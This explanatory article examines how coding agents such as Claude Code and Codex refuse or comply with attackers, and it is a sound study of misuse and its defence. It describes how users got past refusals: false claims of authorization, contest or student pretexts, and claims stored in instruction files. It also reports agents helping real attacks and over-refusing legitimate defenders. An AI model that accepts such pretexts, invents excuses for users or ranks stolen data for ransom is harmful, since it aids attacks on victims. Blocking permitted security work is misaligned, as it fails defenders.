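# How coding agents respond to adversarial prompting and refusals: helpfulness versus safety

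## What happens when a coding agent refuses a request?

A coding agent is an AI model with tools to read and write files, run commands and use a network, and it can work through many steps on a user's behalf. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. Most people use coding agents to write and repair software, but the same skills can help someone break into a computer or build malware, so the companies train their models to decline some requests and add other safeguards. Some users try to get around a refusal, often by lying about who they are or what they have permission to do. How well a refusal stops these users, and how much it hinders honest ones, depends on how the agent works and which safeguard the user has encountered.

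### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a program, called a harness, that offers it tools and runs the ones it requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness sends the model the user's instruction and a list of the available tools. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool request.

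Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the example of a developer who asks the agent to fix a program's failing tests, which are small checks that the program does what it should. The agent runs the tests to see which ones fail, reads the error messages, then finds and reads the relevant source files. It uses this information to plan a fix. It might find, for instance, that a function that calculates dates goes wrong in leap years and that two lines need to change. It edits the file and runs the tests again. If they pass, it reports back in a sentence or two. If one still fails, the new error message is added to the conversation and the agent tries again.

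Even a small job can take a coding agent half a dozen actions after one short instruction. *SWE-chat*, a dataset of 6,000 real coding-agent sessions from open-source developers, contains more than 63,000 user prompts and 355,000 tool calls, or between five and six calls per prompt. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds in a single turn. Often its main output is the code it has changed on the user's machine, and the closing message mostly signals that the work is over.

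### Where a request can stop

Four different mechanisms can stop a request, and they respond to different things. Users tend to say that the AI refused whenever a request fails.

A refusal in the strict sense is the model's own decision, stated in its reply, not to do what the user asked. Models learn to refuse in training. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, for instance, the company trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests such as stealing credentials. A model can refuse at the first message or partway through a task, when a file or command result makes the purpose clearer. Instead of refusing, it can also ask for proof of permission or give a "safe completion", which helps as far as the safety rules allow. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reports that coding models refuse to explain a harmful topic more often than they refuse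 to write the matching code, so they are less consistent than their chat replies suggest. Because a refusal is part of the conversation, the user can reply to it.

A policy block comes from outside the model. The provider runs classifiers, separate and usually smaller AI systems that check requests and replies for signs of misuse. When one triggers, the main model's answer never reaches the user. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a block in April 2026, after Helton asked Claude Code about new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares changes to code. Helton received an error message that cited Anthropic's usage policy and included a link for requesting an adjustment, but gave no reasoning to dispute.

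Some blocks only redirect the request to another model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and told users whenever this happened. The classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. OpenAI similarly sent suspicious GPT-5.3-Codex traffic to the older GPT-5.2. Some logs record a block as a "policy violation", which overstates what happened. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice that a request needs an extra check does not by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation.

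In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness shows a permission prompt on the user's own machine before the agent edits a file or runs a command. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a study for the same article, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among ordinary ones, and only 13.6% rejected it. The testers were working in a mock environment with nothing of their own at stake, which may have made them careless. A classifier caught 89% of the same commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most prompts with that classifier by default.

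Neither the permission prompt nor the classifier that replaces it does much to stop a malicious user. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, quotes documentation that says the classifier checks "whether the action matches what you asked for". This protects users from an agent that oversteps, but an attack the user asked for matches the request, and the user will approve it if prompted. The classifier also blocks actions aimed at infrastructure it does not recognize as trusted. That might hinder an attacker, but the user can switch to another mode, and a quarter of interactive sessions already start with permission checks bypassed.

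Account suspension comes last and is the slowest. It can draw on a pattern across many requests, while the other three mostly act on the current request or action. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access once suspicious activity passes a threshold, and a whole organization can lose access if it has not given each end user a separate identifier. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). These totals cover every kind of violation, and the grounds in Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* include opening an account from an unsupported country, so the totals don't show how many people lost access over hacking.

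### Why an agent has a harder decision than a chatbot

A coding agent's output takes effect at once, whereas someone has to copy a chatbot's harmful script, run it and fix whatever goes wrong. Claude Code keeps snapshots of the files it edits and can restore them, but Anthropic warns that it cannot undo actions on remote systems such as databases. Existing training methods mostly supervise the final reply and neglect the intermediate actions that cause the harm, according to *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026). Gupta, Saha and colleagues tested five open models in *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) and found that 10 to 52% of the harmful requests a model refused in chat led to unsafe tool calls once it had tools.

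Harmful intent can be harder for an agent to recognize when a task takes many steps. A single step of a break-in can look like routine administration, and the user may have stated the purpose dozens of tool calls earlier. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that, in models that handle both images and text, the original harmful intent becomes less salient as tool results accumulate, and the models refuse less. Repeating the original request just before the model's final answer partly reversed the effect. The experiments used image tasks rather than programming, so the size of the effect may differ for coding agents, but long coding sessions accumulate tool output in the same way. An agent that refuses late in a task has also already carried out the earlier steps.

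The hardest part is that a command's text may not show whether it is harmful. Scanning a server for weaknesses is routine maintenance if you own the server and may be a crime if someone else does, but the command is the same. Li and Zhao (2026) formalize the general point in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*. An action *a* oversteps when auth(*a*), the authority it exercises, is not contained in *A*, the authority the user has granted. The text of a command to delete a customer's account is unobjectionable, and any harm depends on how the command relates to facts that appear nowhere in it. They argue that a chatbot's harmful text is different because the harm is in the output, so withholding the output prevents it.

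They conclude that refusal is the wrong tool for agents altogether, and that developers should instead limit what an agent can do from outside the model. For users who mean harm, this goes too far, because many requests are clearly malicious from the text alone. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to ask for ransomware, for example. It also doesn't go far enough, because *A* is the authority that the user grants, and a malicious user will grant it in full. The agent then needs to know whether the target's owner agreed, and it usually has only the user's word for that.

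### Requests that serve attackers and defenders

A dual-use request is one that serves both defenders and attackers. Such requests are common in security work because the standard way to find out whether a system can withstand an attack is to attack it. Authorized testing, also called penetration testing or red teaming, means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A bug bounty is an organization's standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report flaws in its systems within its rules. In a capture-the-flag contest, players score points by breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems and retrieving hidden strings of text.

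In a post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four classes. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and data theft, are much more useful to attackers than to defenders. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, bug bounties and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools could find. Benign use includes debugging, secure coding and installing patches. Anthropic intended to block the whole high-risk class on Fable 5 until it had better ways to give access only to known good actors, even though security professionals do this work daily. It distinguishes legitimate cases from harmful ones by asking "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

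A provider can at least ask whether a user has permission. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a company's in-house attack team that wants looser restrictions must confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorizes each test in advance. An ordinary session has no such step, so the model has only the user's claim of permission, and the wording of that claim doesn't show whether it is true.

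### The user as adversary

In the cases covered here, the user is the adversary and enters the hostile text directly, as an ordinary request. Much of the research on agent security instead concerns prompt injection, in which a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in a web page, a file or a tool's output, and the agent follows them.

Defences against prompt injection do not necessarily protect against a dishonest user. Anthropic reports that in an evaluation it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, and that the average success rate was 0.09% with the extra safeguards off. That is a strong result, but it measures whether an agent follows the user's instructions when text from a third party contradicts them, so an agent that passes every such test can still do what a dishonest user wants.

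### Two kinds of error

An agent facing a dual-use request can err by helping an attacker or by refusing a defender, which is called over-refusal. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused 12.2% of 2,390 conversations, all from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that after the launch of Fable 5, Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, complained that the model rejected anything even tangentially related to security, including a request to read a blog post.

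Reducing one error tends to increase the other because the provider has to separate cases that look alike. A classifier can be thought of as scoring each request by how dangerous it seems and blocking everything above a threshold. Because some attackers' requests score low and some defenders' requests score high, lowering the threshold catches more attackers but also blocks more defenders, and raising it does the reverse. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes pairs of prompts, collected by security practitioners and AI safety experts, that looked much the same yet plausibly called for different decisions. Some pairs differed only in an opening remark or in the operating system involved.

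Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band of requests a "safety margin" and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). After researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

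Most people who ask about security are not criminals, so even an accurate filter can stop more innocent people than attackers. Suppose, for illustration, that one security request in a thousand comes from an attacker, and that a filter catches every attacker but wrongly stops 1% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 requests, it stops 100 attackers and 999 innocent people. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how much damage each attacker would have done with the agent's help and how much harm the delay causes the other 999.

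A better classifier can ease the trade-off between helpfulness and safety. In August 2026, Anthropic refined its classifier for biology questions, which then diverted about 85% fewer requests to a weaker model in testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Many of the requests diverted earlier were everyday questions about health or schoolwork, which a better classifier can learn to recognize. A more lenient classifier would also divert fewer requests, so the figure alone does not prove that this one got better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. Better classification helps less with security requests, because an attacker and a penetration tester may type the same words about the same kind of server. In that case, the provider needs information from outside the conversation about who is asking and who owns the target.

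## What do people tell a coding agent to get past a refusal?

In an ordinary session, only the user can tell a coding agent who owns the target, and the user may lie. A pretext is a false or unverified claim that makes a harmful request look legitimate. Most publicly documented pretexts are short and unimaginative. Users claim they own the target, its owner has agreed to a test, they are studying or taking part in a contest, or they work in security. Some save the claim in a file that the agent reads at the start of every session.

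The broadest evidence comes from an August 2026 analysis by Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, of logs that attackers had left on machines running Claude Code, Codex and similar tools. Most of the time, the attackers simply claimed to have permission and the model complied, whichever company had made it. Some also hid their purpose by splitting up the work or describing it in neutral words. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other technical tricks for fooling the models.

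Talos does not count the sessions or the claims, so "most of the time" is its analysts' impression. The logs come from people who carelessly left them where researchers could find them, and more careful attackers may use better methods. Anyone who gave up at the first refusal would have left little to collect, so pretexts probably look more successful in these logs than they are.

### Ownership and permission

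Claiming ownership is the simplest pretext because an owner needs no one else's permission and, if the claim is true, the request harms no one. Talos found that ownership was among the most common claims in its logs and that in many cases the assertion alone was enough. The claim can cover data as well as machines. One bulk-mail operator said a list of addresses came from the operator's own former users.

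Some users acknowledge that the target belongs to someone else but say the owner has given permission, for example through a penetration testing contract or a bug bounty. Bug bounties are especially hard to judge because the permission is often real and open to anyone who follows the rules, but the user may not intend to follow them.

A person can be both a genuine bounty hunter and an extortionist. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. The attacker claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. If that is true, an agent that asked for evidence of past bounty work could have received a truthful answer.

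### Contests and coursework

Someone who claims to be in a capture-the-flag contest implies that there is no victim. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes how one attacker, whom Google links to China, came to rely on this story. The attacker asked Google's AI model Gemini to find weaknesses in a system that the attacker had already compromised. Gemini declined, saying that a detailed answer would not be safe. The attacker then presented the request as part of a contest, and Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system.

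The attacker seems to have learned from this. *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Joyce, 2025) reports that the attacker kept using the contest story over several weeks to get help with phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware), exploiting particular software, and web shells (small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely). Google eventually disabled the attacker's accounts and other assets. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used the case to strengthen both the classifiers and the model, though Google gives no figures for how much this helped.

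This is better evidence than most because it includes a refusal followed by success. The attacker evidently thought the story was worth keeping. But this is a single exchange, and a model can answer the same question differently on different tries, so a second attempt without the story might have worked too.

An Iranian state-backed group that Google calls TEMP.Zagros used similar stories. After Gemini refused some of its questions about building malware, the group posed as a student working on a final university project, or as someone writing a paper on cybersecurity. It also asked for help with a script that contained the address of its own control server and an encryption key. Google could see these details whether or not the pretext got past Gemini, and used them to disrupt the wider campaign.

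In both cases Gemini gave advice or code, and the attackers still had to use it themselves. Many attackers now have AI do that too. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and found that 80% had misused Claude Code. Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the share among all attackers may differ.

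Talos describes one user who repeatedly called the work a contest while a coding agent carried out thousands of actions against what seemed to be live services. An agent should find this claim easier to doubt than a chatbot would, because it connects to the target and can see what is there. A busy commercial website, for example, does not look much like a practice machine.

### Professional roles

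Other users claim to be security researchers or penetration testers. Even if this is true, they have no more right than anyone else to attack a company that has not agreed to it.

The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that APT31, a hacking group based in China, posed as a security researcher trying out a tool. The group had Gemini analyse attack techniques and test results against specific targets in the United States. Google concluded that this blurred the line between a routine security assessment and reconnaissance for an attack. A later edition (2026) reports that attackers were still often using expert roles by May, and that some told the model itself to act as a senior security specialist. Google's improvements after the contest case had therefore not stopped attackers from using such stories, although Gemini did refuse another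 Chinese group's attempts to build tools that broke Google's rules.

The best-known case of a false professional role is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. In Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, the operators instead told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. In both versions, the role implied permission, since security firms normally test systems whose owners have hired them.

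The story worked long enough for the attackers to launch the campaign. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organizations. It also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

Many security researchers were unconvinced by the disclosure. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, noted that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that let other organizations check whether the same people have attacked them. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* adds that Anthropic did not explain how it had connected the attackers to China. In The Stack's *Backlash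 over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, practitioners complain that they could verify very little. The article also quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accusing Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

Much of the argument was about Anthropic's estimate that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work. Some people who doubted the estimate still accepted the account of what the operators told Claude. One of them, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubts that Claude could have worked so independently, but thinks the attackers got past its restrictions mainly by presenting small tasks as legitimate penetration tests (Live Science, *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*).

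Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, does not believe that attackers can make models "jump through hoops that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Security professionals who routinely get refusals have reason to ask why a spy would do better with the same story.

Outsiders cannot settle this because Anthropic has not published the conversations. But Talos later found the same kind of claim in logs from attackers' own machines, which is evidence that doesn't rely on an AI company's word. That makes the pretext believable, even if one doubts the 80 to 90% figure. Anthropic has also become more forthcoming. In its September 2026 report, it gives indicators of compromise for several newer operations and says that every class of attacker it investigated has since adopted the 2025 group's methods.

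### Claims stored in files

Many coding agents read standing instructions from a file before they start work. In Claude Code this file is called CLAUDE.md, and it might say how to run a project's tests. Some agents also keep memories from one session to the next. Both features save users from repeating what they tell the agent, including lies meant to get past a refusal.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortionist who claimed in a CLAUDE.md file to be testing network security under official support contracts. The same file contained attack methods and priorities for choosing victims. The operation may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a classifier for this type of activity.

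Talos found a fraud operator who had used an AI system's saved memories in much the same way, to describe the user as a penetration tester and every target as approved in advance. Talos considers this a more durable way around safeguards than arguing over each request, because the claim automatically applies to every later session. Each new session includes the stored claim but usually no record of earlier refusals.

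Attackers use these files for more than pretexts. Anthropic's September 2026 report found that influence operations, which covertly try to manipulate public opinion, increasingly rely on persistent memory files and less on individual prompts. The report also describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group that saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions. Anthropic does not say how many such files contain false claims of permission.

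Stored instructions can also help investigators. Talos worked out much of one credential thief's operation from the instruction files, the tools and their output, without recovering any conversations.

### Why unverified claims work

An agent usually cannot check what the user tells it. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents handle authorization, isolates this problem with pairs of requests, one authorized and one not. When models had no information about authorization, they could not tell the two requests apart. They carried out both in 55.2% of pairs and neither in 34.4%. They handled both correctly in only 5.8%, which must have been luck.

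Asking for proof of authorization does not help much if the agent cannot check the proof. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) examined how models justified their actions after complying with hacking requests. Claude Opus 4.5 apologized for having helped and asked for documents proving authorization, but the paper notes that a user could easily have forged them. A link to a bug bounty's public rules is harder to fake, but it shows only that the bounty exists.

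Sometimes the user does not need a pretext. In the same study, 69% of the models' justifications cited a defensive purpose that the user's prompt had not mentioned. The models gave these justifications afterwards, so they may not reveal why the models complied, but they suggest that models readily interpret a request as innocent even when the user gives no innocent reason for it.

Honest professionals say the same things as attackers. Google acknowledges that its attacker's questions would have been harmless coming from a real contestant. Talos found an instruction file that seemed to come from a genuine bounty researcher. It listed the systems the researcher could test and those that were off limits, but an extortionist could write an identical file.

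Talos's analysts had whole collections of files to examine afterwards and still found it hard to tell whether some users were working for a client or had made the client up. The agent has to decide with less information, often within seconds.

Proof of identity, which some providers ask for outside the conversation, also would not show that the target's owner has agreed to the test. A true statement about the user's job or studies would not show this either. Anthropic identified two members of the Chinese-speaking espionage group as university students, one of whom had interned at a security company. They could have truthfully told an agent that they were studying computing.

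Finally, safeguards often judge requests one at a time, and a claim of permission at the start makes each later step look ordinary. The difference between an authorized tester and an attacker may only show up across many requests. For instance, a penetration tester might spend a week on one client's systems, while the group that Anthropic disclosed was attacking about 30 organizations, which no single request would have revealed. Anthropic could therefore detect the campaign from its sustained activity, even though the individual tasks had seemed legitimate to Claude.

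### How much difference a claim makes

A pretext can look more effective in attackers' logs than it is. If a user claims to own a server and the agent then helps, it may have helped because of the claim, or it might have helped anyway. Finding out requires making the same request with and without the claim.

*CyberDualEval* (2026) tested five models on 50 cybersecurity tasks, adding one of four explanations to each request: a study assignment, defensive work, a penetration test for a client, or a benchmark of AI systems. The explanations made little difference to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and a DeepSeek model. They had a larger effect on GPT-5.6 Terra, which correctly refused 54.5% of risky requests without an explanation but only 20.8 to 50.6% with one, depending on the explanation.

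Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, refused every risky request whatever the explanation, but adding an explanation lowered the share of legitimate tasks it helped with from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%. *CyberDualEval* tested only a short explanation before each request, so it does not show what happens when a user keeps arguing or stores the claim in a file. Still, its results suggest that Tentler and Anthropic could both be right, because an explanation that works on one model can fail or backfire on another. *Defensive Refusal Bias* also found that requests stating authorization were refused more often, so an honest professional who explains why they need help may get less help than one who gives no reason.

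## What happened after agents refused real attackers?

Benchmarks such as *CyberDualEval* record how a model answers a request, but not what happens next. A real attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request, argue, open a new session or try another company's model. Coding agents save their conversations on the machine where they run, and in 2026 investigators recovered several collections of these logs that attackers had left exposed.

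In most of the recovered cases, the agent either objected only after doing much of the work or objected early and then gave in. Attackers usually got further help by rewording a request or repeating a false claim. Only one attacker clearly abandoned a model because it would not cooperate, and that attacker succeeded with a different model.

### Logs from a hijacked server

*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, by the malware research group OALABS, describes an attacker who broke into a server and used it to attack other organizations. The server's owner, a friend of the researchers, copied the attacker's working folder before cleaning up the machine. The folder held full installations of Claude Code and Codex and more than 1,000 sessions, which included the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' reasoning. Other files documented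 break-ins at at least 14 companies.

Claude did most of the work. The attacker often supplied only a vague goal and left the agent to find weaknesses, break in and collect data, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). The researchers believe he was an inexperienced young man in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. In one session he had Claude edit his résumé, which gave his full name.

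The agents rarely stopped the attacker, who described his requests as part of an authorized test. In the whole collection of sessions, OALABS found nine policy blocks from Claude and one from Codex, or fewer than one per hundred sessions. Claude was running Opus 4.5 and Codex was running GPT-5.2-Codex. Both models were at least a generation old when the findings came out in June 2026, and OALABS thinks their age may have made them more willing to help.

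The ten blocks do not include every refusal. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* reports that Codex refused several requests, including one to scan live targets without authorization and one to print an API key (a secret code that lets a program use an online service). HEAL Security's *Hackers Using Claude and OpenAI’s Codex for Exploitation, and Data Exfiltration Activities* found Codex more likely than Claude to refuse direct hacking tasks. The attacker gave Codex a much smaller role, mostly researching criminal markets and checking suspicious activity on his own machines. Its refusals may be the reason, or he may have had more access to Claude.

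Most of the refusals came after the break-ins, when the attacker wanted to make money from the stolen data. According to Help Net Security, both agents often recognized that a legitimate tester would not do this. HEAL Security reports that the agents also tended to refuse when he targeted individuals and families.

When a request was blocked, he reworded it in milder terms and stressed the supposed authorization more, which was usually enough. He eventually got a list of ways to profit, including extortion, selling the data and stealing money directly. In another session, Claude wrote a report titled "Goldmine" that ranked the breached companies by how much ransom the stolen information might bring.

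Claude had also been pricing the data as it went. After each successful break-in, it drafted a report like one a client would expect from a real penetration test. In these reports, Claude estimated what the attacker could earn, whereas a genuine report might estimate what a breach would cost the client. The same kind of advice could trigger a block in one session and pass in another.

The logs contain no evidence that he made any money. The blocks probably had little to do with this, because he got the advice anyway. He may have lacked the skill to use it, or he may have profited after the server's owner copied the folder, which is when the record ends.

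Banning the account would not have solved the problem either, because the attacker's folder contained more stolen Claude installations. A ban would have cut off the account's owner, a software developer who had used Claude for website design and other harmless projects. An intruder had broken into the developer's server on 2 February 2026 and copied everything to another machine two weeks later. Another attacker, a political hacker described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026*, used stolen API keys to attack multiple victims.

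### The Mexican government breaches

An attacker who targeted the Mexican government met resistance much earlier. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, disclosed the case in February 2026 after finding the attacker's conversations with Claude among publicly exposed traces of recent attacks. It published a full technical report on 10 April. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* reports that the attacker broke into nine government organizations between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, and that Gambit recovered 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands that AI had carried out, or about five commands per prompt. The April count of nine replaces Gambit's earlier total of ten agencies and a financial institution, which Paganini (2026) reported in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*.

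The attacker told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty and asked it to test the federal tax authority. According to Bloomberg's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Mexican Data Trove* (2026), Claude warned early on that the requests seemed malicious. It balked when the attacker added rules about deleting logs and command history. It called these rules "red flags" and said that a genuine bounty hunter has to document their actions for the report and has no need to hide them.

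Claude's objection was well reasoned. Claude could not check whether the tax authority had agreed to a test, but the instructions contradicted the attacker's story. The objection did not stop the attack, however. The attacker stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook, which Gambit says got past its safeguards. An Anthropic representative told Bloomberg that the attacker kept probing until they found a way through.

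Claude kept refusing some requests after that. According to an unsigned summary, *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, the April report records that Claude questioned whether the operation was legitimate, asked for evidence of authorization and declined to produce certain tools. Anthropic's representative said that Claude "occasionally" refused during the campaign. Given the more than 5,000 completed commands, these refusals seem to have been interruptions that the attacker could work around.

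The attacker also used OpenAI's models, but it is not clear that Claude's refusals were the reason. According to the unsigned summary, the attacker switched to GPT-4.1 for tasks Claude had rejected. Bloomberg says only that the attacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems or needed more information. The figures look more like a division of labour than a response to refusals. Claude handled about 75% of the remote commands, while a custom program of more than 17,000 lines used GPT-4.1 to analyse data from 305 servers and produce 2,597 reports. A program that size was probably a regular part of the operation, though the attacker may still have moved individual requests to OpenAI's models because Claude refused them.

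OpenAI told Bloomberg that its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to violate its policies. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports, unless OpenAI meant only the requests it had recognized as violations. Analysing data from a server can look like ordinary administration, so OpenAI may never have noticed the reports.

Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. OpenAI also banned the attacker's accounts. By then, according to Gambit, the attacker had taken 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Gambit did not know what, if anything, the attacker had done with the government identities they sought.

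Several of the alleged victims dispute this. The tax authority said a review of its access logs found no evidence of a breach. The electoral institute said it had identified no unauthorized access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. Monterrey's water utility reported no intrusions in the second half of 2025, but the campaign began in late December, so that statement covers only the campaign's first days. The tax authority's review may also be inconclusive, because the attacker had wanted to delete logs.

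Gambit had a commercial interest in the story, since it published the research on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Anthropic's response is good evidence that the conversations took place and that Claude both refused and complied. It is weaker evidence about the amount of stolen data, because Anthropic could see what passed through its models but not the agencies' records.

Similar attacks continued after the bans. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found attackers targeting Mexican government bodies and a transport organization in April 2026, and the servers supporting the attacks were still active in June. These attackers ran their own copy of NextChat, an interface that lets a user switch between models from different companies. Unit 42 relates this activity to the case Gambit reported but does not plainly say that the same person was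 responsible.

### A denial-of-service tool

One user in the logs that Talos collected wanted a denial-of-service tool, which floods a target with traffic until it stops working. The user did not seem to know much about programming and claimed to be testing protections for a home network. After some discussion of the intended targets, the model built the tool.

The tool was meant to control a large number of devices. After the user asked for changes, and as more devices connected, the model began to warn the user and object. The user, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, repeatedly insisted that the devices were their own virtual machines (simulated computers) and that the traffic was only a simulation. The model objected more strongly as the conversation went on.

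Talos credits the model for this but points out that it had already delivered the basic functions. The objections still hindered the user, who did not understand the code well enough to fix it and had to persuade the model again whenever something broke. Talos thinks the user could have made money from attacks if the model kept helping. A competent programmer could have taken the first working version and finished it alone.

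### A bulk mailer

In another Talos case, the model raised a sound objection and then found reasons to drop it. The user was building a system to send real emails to tens of millions of old addresses to see which still worked. Each message looked like a routine notice about an account with Tubely, an old social website. One list consisted of 20 million customers of BigBasket, a different company.

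When the user asked whether the plan was legal, the model distinguished a company cleaning up its own mailing list from someone writing to strangers. It said that BigBasket's customers had never signed up for Tubely, so a message about their "account" would mislead them. It called the plan "phishing-adjacent", which the user disputed on legal grounds. The model conceded part of the argument but maintained that the messages were deceptive.

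Then the user claimed that the addresses belonged to former Tubely members. The model accepted this at once and wrote that "the ethical question evaporates". The lists were still named after other businesses, which should have raised suspicion, but the model explained the names by assuming that staff had chosen them when exporting the data. The user had not suggested this, and had elsewhere described the lists as separate groups of people from outside Tubely.

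The reversal matters because the model already had the information it needed. In many of the previous cases, an agent could not tell whether the user was lying. Here, the model had used the names of the lists as evidence against the user a few messages earlier, then reinterpreted it to fit the new claim. Asking the user for more explanation would not have helped much if the model was going to invent one itself.

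The model went on to act as the project's main developer and run the system, though not very well. The system's email authentication remained faulty throughout the recorded sessions, and Gmail eventually began limiting how much of the mail it accepted. Those limits slowed the operation more than the model's objection had. The user later planned a campaign to promote a mobile game to the same people, and the model drafted emails that exploited a political rivalry in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. It is unclear from the logs whether the user sent them.

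### A move to an uncensored model

The most persistent pushback in the Talos cases came before the attack was under way. A Spanish-speaking user had set up an agent with OpenClaw, an open-source system for running AI agents, and given it the identity of a criminal hacker. The user wanted it to find weaknesses in a Telegram Mini App, a small program that runs inside the messaging service. When the model pushed back, the user spent a long time trying to persuade it.

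The user eventually switched to an uncensored model, one trained or altered to answer requests that mainstream models refuse, and it did the work without refusing. Once the user had established a method, the agent worked through a list of targets on its own and wrote a report on each. In at least one case it copied an app's entire database, with records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets. It also prepared a withdrawal of funds, although Talos does not say that any money left the account.

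The user also built their own software, including an altered copy of one victim's app that sent wallet connections to a server the user controlled, and a separate program for managing it. Talos concluded that this was a working product.

The first model's resistance evidently slowed the user down. The logs allow an unusually direct comparison because the same person pursued the same goal with both models, but this is only one person, and most of the attackers did not look for an uncensored model. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers mostly used closed models, which companies run on their own servers and protect with their own safeguards. Simply claiming to have permission was usually enough to get these models to help, so the hackers had little reason to switch.

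### Why refusals often came late

Agents resisted both the attacker in the OALABS logs and the denial-of-service user mostly late in the attack, probably for much the same reason. A false story has to explain every new request, which gets harder as an attack progresses. An authorized tester looks for weaknesses and breaks in, just as a criminal does, but has no reason to ask what the stolen data would sell for. Similarly, someone testing a home network has no need for 2,000 televisions. The agent therefore had much better grounds for suspicion by the end than at the start, when it had little except the user's word to go on.

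A late refusal could also prevent less harm. Claude could withhold advice on extortion, but the attacker already had the companies' data. The denial-of-service user still depended on the model for repairs. A late refusal is most useful when the attacker still needs the agent for something they cannot easily do themselves or get elsewhere.

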